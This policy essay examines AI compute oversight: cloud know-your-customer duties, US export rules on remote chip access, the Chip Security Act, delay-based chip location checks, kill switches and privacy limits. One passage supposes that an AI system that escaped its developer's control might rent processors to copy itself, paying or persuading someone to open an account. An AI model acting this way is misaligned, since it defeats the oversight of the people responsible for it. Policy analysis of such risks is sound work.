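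This argument is fairly weak for carriers. Cox could easily cut off a subscriber, as it did over unpaid bills, but it couldn't tell who in a household had downloaded the music, and cutting off the account would have punished everyone in the household. The argument is stronger for cloud companies, because a large account usually belongs to one organisation, and a careful check would cost little compared with that customer's bill.

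But the argument justifies liability only for harm that a company could have prevented cheaply. A law could therefore list the required steps, such as establishing who owns a very large account and responding to a specific, credible warning within a few days. Taking those steps would protect a company from liability, and the damages for skipping them would be capped. Companies would then have less incentive to refuse customers who seem only slightly suspicious.

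After *Cox*, Congress can't assume that a safe harbour alone will change how companies behave. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could define secondary copyright liability in statute or make some of the DMCA's conditions mandatory. An AI law would need to do something similar, because a cloud company has no reason to meet a safe harbour's conditions if courts wouldn't hold it liable anyway.

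## What can a cloud provider check, report and stop?

A law that makes cloud companies check their customers must require only checks the companies can carry out. Heim and colleagues divide cloud companies' possible duties into four roles. A securer protects customers' models from theft and sabotage. A record keeper stores basic information about who used how much computing. A verifier checks customers' identities and whether they describe their work accurately, and an enforcer restricts customers who break the rules. A legislature can combine any of these roles with a duty to report to the government.

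| Role | What the provider needs | What it usually has already | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guarded buildings, access controls, ways to detect intruders | Most of this, because customers pay for it | A shared standard for protecting model weights |
| Record keeper | Usage records tied to a customer | Invoices, log-in records, hours of processor use | Totals across several providers |
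| Verifier | Identity checks, a way to tell training from other work | Payment details, processor activity, network traffic | Proof of who owns the customer, which data it used and which tests it ran |
| Enforcer | The ability to suspend accounts or withhold processors | Both, for customers who don't pay | A clear legal order, and a way to recognise a banned model |

A cloud provider can enforce a rule only if someone can verify whether customers are following it. If a law required a licence for any training run above 10^26 operations, the provider could measure the run, ask for the licence and cut off a customer who had none. But it couldn't enforce a ban on training on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, because it normally doesn't see customers' data. It would have the same problem with a rule that developers must run a particular safety test. Providers are therefore much better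 placed to enforce rules about how much computing customers use, who they are and whether they have a licence than rules about what a model learns.

### The know-your-customer proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how a bank-style scheme might work. If a customer's bills show that it has passed a threshold number of operations, the provider would gather information about it, look for signs of fraud and keep records. The provider would report the customer to the Department of Commerce if it matched a high-risk profile written by the government. Commerce could also forbid providers to sell above-threshold computing to companies on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply.

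Egan and Heim also want providers to cooperate to catch customers who split their work among several of them. Competitors who exchange lists of their biggest customers risk breaking antitrust law, so the government would need to publish guidance on what providers may share.

An AI system that escaped its developer's control might try to rent processors to run copies of itself. Requiring every large account to belong to a real person or company would also make this harder, though the system might still persuade or pay somebody to open an account.

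Egan and Heim oppose a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They argue that a ban would take business from American companies and push China to develop its own supply. They also prefer controls on cloud access to controls on chips, because a seller can't take back an exported chip, while a cloud company can shut off a customer at any time. This argument is good when a customer wants to run a model for the public, since the customer has to keep renting. It is weaker for training, because the customer may already have saved a nearly finished model elsewhere before being shut off.

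### The executive orders and the 2024 proposed rule

American policy on cloud customers began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers under false names and dropping them before investigators arrived. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty for cloud providers to report foreign customers who train powerful models that could help with cyberattacks. The department put both duties into one proposed rule in January 2024.

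The identity checks would have covered every foreign customer of an American company that rents out processing, storage or networks, including customers on a free trial. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run the same checks. A provider would have collected the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and found out who ultimately owned a corporate customer. There was no minimum size, so the same checks would have applied to a foreign student renting a five-dollar server and a foreign laboratory renting 20,000 processors. Providers would also have had to question American customers, because they can't tell who is foreign without asking.

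The reporting duty was narrower. A provider would have had 15 days to tell Commerce about a foreign customer's training run if the model might be useful for malicious cyber activity, such as finding software flaws or controlling an attack remotely. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chips and the customer's plans to protect the weights.

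A provider can hardly predict whether an unfinished model will be good at hacking, so Commerce planned to publish technical conditions for identifying a model of concern. Until then, Biden's order defined one as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in a single data centre, on a cluster with a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second.

Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. He left in place his own 2021 order, which still supports the identity checks, but the duty to report training runs lost its main legal basis. No final rule seems to have followed. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, as the news agency IANS reported in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole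 with Cloud Security Act* (2026). There would be little need for the bill if reporting were already compulsory. Permission to report would reassure a provider that fears being sued by a customer, but the provider would still gain nothing by reporting a customer that pays it millions of dollars.

### What would 10^26 operations look like to a provider?

An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a real training run. At that rate, one processor would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours, to complete 10^26 operations. With 20,000 processors, the run takes 145 days.

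At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, the customer would pay about $139 million. The job would occupy most of a large building and use roughly 25 to 30 megawatts of electricity. The provider would have to reserve the machines in advance, and its engineers would probably help set them up. Any provider would notice this customer, even if it knew nothing about the model.

But under Biden's temporary definition, the provider would not have had to report the run. At top speed in the usual training format, 20,000 H100s perform only about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of the required cluster speed. A faster number format would double that, which is still less than half the required speed. The customer would exceed the threshold for total operations but avoid the definition by training more slowly on a smaller cluster. Commerce could have closed this gap when setting its own technical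 conditions.

A customer who wanted to hide could also divide the work. The table uses the same processors and the same assumed price.

| Arrangement | Operations each provider sees | Each provider's bill |
|---|---|---|
| One provider, 20,000 processors for 145 days | 10^26 | $139 million |
| Five providers at once, 4,000 processors each for 145 days | 2 × 10^25 | $28 million |
| Five providers in turn, 20,000 processors each for 29 days | 2 × 10^25 | $28 million |
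| The developer's own machines | There is no provider | None |

Using five providers at once is awkward because the sites must keep exchanging model updates over long distances, which slows the training and creates unusual traffic. It is much easier for the customer to use them in turn, saving the model every 29 days, copying the file to the next provider and continuing the training there. No provider sees more than a fifth of the threshold, so a reporting rule based only on each provider's own total would miss the run.

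Each of the five providers would still have a $28 million customer, so a regulator could find the full run by adding up their records, unless the group rented through five front companies with different directors. If the group registered one of them in Delaware, its provider would see an American customer, and the 2024 proposal covered only foreign ones. Heim and colleagues would extend record keeping to domestic customers who rent at this scale, citing the risk of dangerous AI development at home.

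If the group uses its own machines, no provider can report it. It can also avoid most of the training by starting with someone else's open-weight model. If adapting that model takes only 10^24 more operations, the group will use about 700,000 processor-hours and pay $1.4 million, which is not an unusual bill for a customer of a large cloud company.

### The November 2026 export rule

The United States now requires some checks on cloud customers through export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that they did not cover providing computing power through a cloud, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Until the rules changed, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia chip could legally rent one in Malaysia.

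That changed on 19 November 2026 with an interim final rule, a kind that takes effect before public comment. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. A data centre that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence.

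The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including the customers' indirect owners. The bureau will decide licence applications case by case. Data centres that already had customers requiring a licence have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or drop those customers. Otherwise, they may face export restrictions.

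The amount that counts as significant is small, equal to about 750 H100s. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million. BIS calculates a chip's score by multiplying its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. A customer would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations on 750 of them.

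This rule would catch both of the divided runs in the table if the customer were openly Chinese and the data centres were abroad. Each provider would supply at least 4,000 processors, more than five times the limit. To use 20,000 processors without reaching the limit, the customer would need at least 27 unconnected data centres, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. A limit on how many chips a customer can use at once is harder to evade than a limit on total operations, because a customer can't avoid it by switching providers every month.

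The rule has other weaknesses. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. The same chips can run these systems and train language models, so a data centre that relies on the exemption needs some way to tell the two uses apart. The rule also depends on where a company is based, so it wouldn't affect a dangerous group in a country without an embargo. And because it controls exports, it seems not to cover chips that have never left the United States, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent chips in Virginia.

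BIS applied an old statute to a new service after years of treating that service differently, as the FCC did when it extended CALEA to broadband. Its legal position is stronger than the FCC's was, because it has long regulated what happens to exported chips and because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. But Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "contestable", and companies that relied on the 2009 advice have reason to challenge them.

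### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the question by statute. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that Commerce can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. If the bill became law, Commerce could require a licence for a foreign customer to use a controlled chip over the internet, as it already does for shipping the chip. Commerce would still have to decide whom to restrict and how much computing to allow.

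The act didn't become law on its own, but similar language may be about to pass. In July Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version of the annual defence bill (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). Its main provision would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Banks's act now also covers Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, in language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave negotiators the last approval they needed when he endorsed a group of chip bills that includes Banks's act (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

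By 4 December congressional leaders had still not released the combined defence bill, so it was unclear how closely it followed the House act. If the final text covers only overseas data centres, it will give the November rule a firmer legal basis but leave out chips in the United States. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure has a better chance of becoming law if it is part of one. But last year Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove an earlier chip measure from the defence bill, and the final version left it out.

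### What can cloud companies learn from banks?

American banks have identified customers and reported suspicious ones for decades. They file millions of suspicious activity reports a year and see no result from most of them. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 banks about their activity in 2017. Their systems had produced about 16 million alerts, from which the banks filed some 640,000 reports. At the typical bank that kept count, the police followed up on 4 per cent of reports. The true share of useful reports is probably higher, because the institute wants lighter rules and investigators can use a report without calling the bank.

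Reporting has not stopped much money laundering. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized about 0.2 per cent of criminal money in the financial system. This figure leaves out criminals who gave up or paid more to hide their money, so it doesn't show that the checks are useless. But it suggests that a similar scheme for cloud providers would catch careless customers more often than well-funded ones.

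The number of false alarms depends heavily on how many customers a provider examines. Suppose five barred groups are hiding among 1,000 very large customers, and a check flags four of the five but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the lawful customers. That makes 24 flags, of which one in six is correct, and a small team could investigate them all. If the provider applied the same check to a million foreign accounts, it would still flag four of the groups, but it would also flag about 20,000 lawful customers, and investigators would probably miss the four.

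A high threshold is more useful for cloud companies than for banks, because training a leading model requires renting an enormous amount of computing power, while a terrorist attack may cost only a few thousand dollars. But the threshold needs regular review, as Egan and Heim accept. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s, and Congress left the figure unchanged for half a century while inflation made it cover far more ordinary business. A fixed threshold for AI would instead cover too little, because a growing number of dangerous models would fall below it as training methods improved.

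Unlike cloud companies, banks are also immune from customers' lawsuits over suspicious activity reports and can share information with one another about suspected money laundering under a 2001 law. A similar information-sharing law for cloud companies would make it much easier to connect the five accounts in the divided training run. It would also let competitors discuss each other's customers, so it would have to restrict what they could share and who could see it.

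Small providers would pay proportionately more. An identity-checking team that costs $500,000 a year would take 5 per cent of revenue at a company with $10 million in sales, but a negligible share of Amazon's. Microsoft, which has publicly proposed know-your-customer rules for AI computing, may well be sincere, but it can also afford them more easily than its smaller competitors. A threshold of thousands of advanced chips would solve most of this problem, because few small companies have that many to rent.

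### Objections from industry and civil-liberties advocates

Cloud companies most often complain that customers will leave for foreign competitors with fewer rules. This was a serious objection to the 2024 proposal, which applied to American providers and their resellers. It is a weaker objection to the November rule, which also covers American chips in foreign companies' data centres. Customers could still move to clouds that use non-American or smuggled chips, and the size of that risk depends on how much computing those clouds can supply.

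Providers also object that they can't be responsible for work they have deliberately arranged not to see. A law could meet this objection by requiring them only to add up processor-hours, ask each very large customer to declare what it is doing, and investigate if the declaration conflicts with the records. For example, a customer who claims to be serving a chatbot to the public should have a lot of outside traffic. The customer could fake some of that traffic, but this would cost money and might leave other traces.

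Uncertainty is a more immediate problem for companies covered by the November rule. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to find out whether BIS would count them as one, and to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Separation is expensive, and BIS could change the definition after a company has paid for it. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027 but must comply with it in the meantime.

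Identity checks threaten civil liberties more when they cover small accounts. A dissident or a journalist's source may have good reason to rent a small server anonymously. An identity rule like the one proposed in 2024 would require the provider to collect that person's name, which a hacker or a hostile government might later obtain. A company that spends $28 million on processors doesn't need anonymity and has usually identified itself to its supplier already.

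Egan and Heim's scheme would put customers' privacy at risk, although they argue that it needs no sacrifice of privacy because providers already have the records of how much computing customers use. A government, unlike a provider, can arrest customers, and it may later want records collected for export control to use in tax or immigration cases. The state's power to demand such records also has constitutional limits. A statute could reduce the risk by naming the permitted uses, setting a date for deleting the records and requiring a court order for any other use.

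If Congress returns to identity checks, it could require them only for customers who rent at least about 700,000 processor-hours a year, or $1.4 million worth at the price assumed here. This threshold would cover every rented arrangement in the table and the adapted open-weight model. It would exempt students, dissidents and almost every small business, so providers would have few enough customers to check that they could check each one properly.

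## Should location checks or shut-offs be built into AI chips?

Chip makers often lose track of chips soon after selling them, so a buyer can violate export controls without anyone in the United States noticing. Some legislators want exported chips to report their location, and at least one wants them to stop working without a licence. Critics compare such ideas to the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s to let the police listen to encrypted telephone calls.

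### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The NSA had designed it, and manufacturers would put it in telephones to encrypt calls. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, a government body in the Commerce Department and another in the Treasury would each hold half of that key, and neither half could be used alone.

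At the start of each call, the two telephones set up a new key for that call only. The chip encrypted a copy of the call key with its secret key, and sent the encrypted copy along with its serial number and a short checksum. Police with a court order would read the serial number, ask both agencies for their halves of the chip's secret key, decrypt the call key and listen. The chip at the other end would not decrypt the call unless the checksum was valid, so callers couldn't just leave out the part meant for the police.

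In 1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a way round this. The checksum had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values, so a computer could generate random data until some of it passed. The other chip would then decrypt the message, but the police would recover a useless key. On the prototype Blaze tested, finding data that passed took about 42 minutes on average, which is too slow for a telephone call but acceptable for an email. The flaw helped people evade the police but didn't let strangers listen in, which was a separate risk from theft of the escrowed keys.

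Clipper failed mainly because hardly anyone outside the government bought it. The encryption method was secret, so most experts couldn't check it. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose calls the U.S. government could decrypt, and anyone who wanted strong encryption could get software such as PGP for free. By 1996 the government had moved on to other escrow plans, which also failed.

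### Locating a chip, checking its work and switching it off

The Clipper comparison is fair to some proposals for AI chips and unfair to others, because people use it against three quite different capabilities.

A chip that reports its location needs a secret key to identify itself and software that answers messages from an outside server. An intruder who took over the server would learn roughly where the chips are and could falsify reports, but could not use the reports to read customers' data or stop their work. The software adds some risk, because any program that accepts outside messages can have flaws, and this one might run on every exported chip.

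Remote attestation lets a verifier check some facts about what a chip is running. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its software, signs it with its secret key and sends it to the verifier, which compares it with a list of approved fingerprints. Nvidia already offers this for confidential computing, so that customers can check that nobody has tampered with a rented machine. Nvidia's version shows which version of the chip's own software is running, but not which model a customer is training. To prove which model it is training, the customer would have to let the system fingerprint its training program as well, and the verifier would need to know what that program does. The verifier would then accumulate information about developers' unpublished work. A thief who extracted a chip's signing key could also forge its proofs. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from hardware designed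 to protect them, usually with physical access to the machine, which a smuggler would also have.

Remote disabling is much more dangerous, because whoever controls it can stop many customers' work at once. If a million chips rent for $2 an hour each, stopping them for a day would cost their owners $48 million in rent, and their customers could lose far more. A simple kill switch would also work badly against smugglers, who can keep a chip off the internet so that it never receives the command. Honest customers would stay connected and bear the risk of a shutdown.

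An operating licence avoids that weakness because the chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new permission. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require operating licences for advanced chips, with the system verifying the licence before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review.

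But an attacker could then stop lawful chips by blocking renewals. Suppose each licence lasts 90 days, chips renew only on the last day, and the renewal dates are spread evenly. A week-long failure of the licence server would stop about 8 per cent of chips. With one-day licences, the same failure would stop all of them within a day. Longer licences are safer for honest customers, but they let a smuggled chip run for longer.

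### How a delay shows where a chip is

Location verification means checking which country a chip is in. GPS works poorly for this because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed measuring delays instead.

A landmark server, a computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the manufacturer's record for that chip. The chip can't prepare its answer in advance because it doesn't have the number until the server sends it.

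A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. Because it has to go to the chip and back, each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 km away.

A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would therefore rule out China, because even the main island of Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is more than 1,800 km away. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to do the same. The reply time also includes the chip's own processing, so if the chip takes 4 milliseconds to sign the number, the circle's radius grows by 400 km unless the server can safely subtract that time.

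Several landmark servers can narrow the area, since the chip must be inside all of their circles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to place a chip in most countries, but not if the data centre is close to a border.

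Busy networks and indirect cables add delay, which can make a chip look further away than it is, but it is hard to make it look closer. The usual calculation assumes that signals travel through ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel faster through air, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a regulator that wants a strict limit should allow 1,500 km for a reply that takes 10 milliseconds round trip. A fast radio link over that distance would be expensive and hard for a smuggler to hide, but a short one might be enough near a border.

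A successful check proves that a device holding the chip's secret key was within a certain distance at that moment. If somebody has copied the key, the device may not be the chip. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip or what for. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet without triggering an alarm, which is why the November export rule deals with remote access separately.

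If a chip doesn't reply at all, the regulator learns much less. The chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or in a secure data centre with no internet connection. Delay checks therefore reveal little before a customer installs the chips. Suppose 1 per cent of a million exported chips don't reply for innocent reasons, and another 1,000 don't reply because they were smuggled. Only one in eleven of the chips that don't reply would be smuggled. The regulator could do better by looking for whole shipments that never reply, since innocent failures are unlikely to affect 500 chips from the same order.

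### Who would run the servers?

The system depends on landmark servers in secure places, a reliable record of each chip's key, and an up-to-date list of where each chip should be. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen recommend that a single organisation keep that list, even if a chip changes hands several times. They want a third party certified by BIS, the export-control agency, to run the servers, because a chip maker would have a conflict of interest if finding a smuggled chip could lose it a customer.

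The servers should be cheap. The think tank IAPS estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 of them at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in all, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IAPS research also suggested that the software update might cost less than $1 million. Using ordinary Google cloud servers, as a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips did, could make the system cheaper still. These estimates leave out the cost of inspectors, who would have to visit suspicious sites.

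CSET considers the whole scheme affordable but warns that its weaknesses have received too little attention. It expects delay checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, and recommends physical inspections to follow them up. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls can replace institutional enforcement. By CSET's account they can't, because inspectors still have to check the leads in person.

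### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with Foster as the Democratic co-lead in the House. The Senate bill, as introduced, would have required location verification on covered chips within 180 days of becoming law. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gives the vote as 42–0.

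In June, Huizenga offered a later text for the House defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It covers advanced data-centre chips exported to any country, but not chips inside the United States. The Commerce Department could choose among several methods and vary them by region or company.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audit or inventory | The chips were in the approved building on the day of the visit | Visits are slow, and an operator with notice can prepare |
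| Company attestation | A US-based or otherwise trusted company confirms that it still controls its chips | Commerce has to trust the company and its records |
| Signal to a landmark server | A device with the chip's key was within a certain distance | Offline chips can't answer |

In the table, "attestation" means a company's statement about its stock of chips, not the cryptographic proof that a chip produces. Such a statement is useful for data centres kept offline for security reasons.

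Under the June text, Commerce would have 210 days to recommend methods to Congress, 270 days to propose rules and one year to put them into force. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, exporters would have to comply by the end of 2027. Commerce would also have two years to study stronger mechanisms, and could take two more to require them.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that these deadlines are too long and that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the second point is sound, because an operator who knows the date of an audit could borrow chips to fill the racks. The bill has also become weaker since March. The committee's version required Commerce to write a rule for reporting chips that fail a check, whereas under the June text the rule "may include" such a requirement. If the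 rule omits it, Commerce might never learn that a chip had failed.

Shao (2026) argues that the bill is ambiguously worded, lacks enforcement mechanisms, and could harm the American chip industry without stopping smugglers. The June text partly addresses the enforcement criticism by treating any violation as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act, which carries penalties. It also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and other conditions are met.

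The bill's best chance of becoming law is now the annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), republished by Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate version would include it, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chip-making equipment. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 219–206 on 22 July, MeriTalk reported. By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three measures, according to Faisal, though the final deadlines and exceptions may differ from those in Huizenga's version.

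### Does the bill forbid a kill switch?

In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety campaign group, defends the bill and claims that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The June wording is weaker. It bars anyone from interpreting the act as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The same part of the bill leaves Commerce's other export-control powers untouched and does not stop a chip maker from adding a shut-off voluntarily.

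The planned study of stronger mechanisms must cover ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. A shut-off would be an obvious way to prevent unauthorised use. The clause on kill switches probably means that Commerce couldn't cite this act as an instruction to require one, but a plain prohibition would be clearer.

The CAIS Action Fund also argues that location checks differ from Clipper because they need no new hardware, can't read data, and would be a transparent process that companies control. The point about data is the most convincing, since Clipper existed to reveal what people said, and a delay measurement doesn't contain any of their communications. Avoiding new hardware makes the feature cheaper and easier to remove, but doesn't make it secure.

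The campaign group is only partly right that location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report. Huizenga's text lets Commerce verify chips' locations itself and keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory. Either way, customers can't assume that the government won't have the data.

### Nvidia and its critics

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features, but published no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. Nvidia answered in early August with a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." The company cited Clipper as a warning and argued that deliberately weakening a chip would help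 hackers. It also distinguished hardware backdoors from optional software that the user controls.

Industry groups opposed the bill on practical grounds. In a July 2025 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association and others asked for a full feasibility review before Congress imposed what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements, Transformer reported. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

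Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately disagreed. He recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment, so Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, is the only source for the quotation. Nvidia's actions since then make his account easier to believe.

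On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the location and identity of their chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software is free and, according to Nvidia, already monitors more than 100,000 chips. It estimates the chips' locations from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

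Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. He changed his position while Congress was investigating Nvidia's export compliance and his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, so political pressure probably contributed to the change.

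The new requirement largely refutes the argument that location checks are infeasible, at least for cooperative customers with connected chips. It also undermines the distinction Nvidia drew in 2025, because software that a customer has to install is no longer optional. But it will miss many smugglers, because a shell company that buys chips to send them to China may never open a data centre, and Nvidia's announcement was about neoclouds, not every foreign buyer. Nvidia will also be checking its own customers, a conflict of interest that CSET would avoid by having a third party do the checks.

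Supporters of the bill include FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Heritage's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that companies could choose the method that suits them and that advanced chips can already prove their identity. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants every exported chip tagged so that officials can tell which country it goes to. The CAIS Action Fund says reliable checks could let the United States export more chips to trusted partners while preventing smuggling. The June text partly supports this, because Commerce would have to consider looser export rules for chips that have the mechanisms.

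### Will foreign customers trust the chips?

Opponents reply that customers may buy elsewhere if they think Washington can watch or control their computers. The Clipper chip shows this can happen, but its customers could use free software instead. A company that needs thousands of Nvidia's best chips has no equally good alternative, although Huawei is trying to provide one. Buyers might therefore accept location checks for now while investing in Chinese chips for later.

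China has its own reasons to encourage distrust, and it objects to much more than tracking. In July 2026 its embassy in Washington condemned all three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Removing the location checks would not satisfy that objection. The bill needs the trust of customers in Malaysia or the Gulf, who would have reason to ask for published software that their own experts can examine.

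Officials already track some shipments without changing the chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a 2025 Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments they considered likely to end up in China. Like a traditional wiretap, this method targets particular suspects and isn't built into the whole network. It doesn't endanger a customer's computers, but the tracking ends when somebody finds the tracker or throws away the packaging, and its secrecy may worry foreign buyers more than an open check would.

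### What the wiretap cases imply

An intruder would learn much less from a delay check, which reveals a chip's rough location, than from a wiretap system, which reveals private conversations and a list of people under investigation. By that comparison, location checks deserve much less suspicion than Clipper or CALEA, and past wiretap breaches are not a good reason to reject them.

The Salt Typhoon hack is a good reason to keep location checks separate from other systems. The hackers reached two carriers' wiretap systems from elsewhere in the network, and a location server that could also install software or manage chips would give an intruder a similar path to a more valuable target. An export check doesn't require data on a chip's health or power use, but Fleet Intelligence monitors chips' health as well as their location, and the CAIS Action Fund itself notes that power readings could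 reveal when a developer is training a model.

Commerce's record of chips and users would also attract spies, because it could reveal how many chips each foreign customer has, a number that cloud companies guard closely. Commerce could reduce the harm by storing only each chip's country and approved site and deleting old measurements after a few months. It could also pay outside experts to test the servers repeatedly, as Blaze proposed for wiretap equipment.

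A remote shut-off has nearly all the features that made wiretap systems dangerous, and it could also interrupt lawful work around the world. The case for one would be stronger if location checks, surprise inspections and prosecutions had failed, and if a smuggled chip could cause harm before investigators had time to act. Neither condition has been established. When a customer's chips disappear, BIS can deny that customer further exports, and Nvidia can stop repairing the customer's machines. Those penalties leave the missing chips running, but they make the next shipment harder to get and can't shut down an innocent customer's data centre by mistake.

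## May the state compel access to private AI work and conversations?

Officials can learn where a chip is and who rents it without learning what the customer does with it. To find that out, they may want a cloud customer's code, data and model weights, or a user's conversations with a chatbot. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment's bar on unreasonable searches and the First Amendment's protection of speech limit what the state can demand. European courts have set similar limits under human-rights law.

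### Invoices and usage records

The state's claim is strongest for billing and usage records. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In 1976 the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a bank customer's cheques, and in 1979 it did the same for the numbers a telephone subscriber dialled. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) argues that the doctrine also covers a cloud customer's payment details, internet addresses and processor hours, because the provider uses these to run its business.

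The Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conducted a search when they obtained a week of a suspect's location records from his mobile carrier. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided after Lu wrote, went further. Police with no suspect in a bank robbery had used a warrant to make Google search its location records for phones within 150 metres of the bank. Google produced anonymous records for 19 users, and the police narrowed these to three, including the man later charged. The Court held, six to three, that this was a search, even though the records covered only two hours and the man had switched on Google's location log himself.

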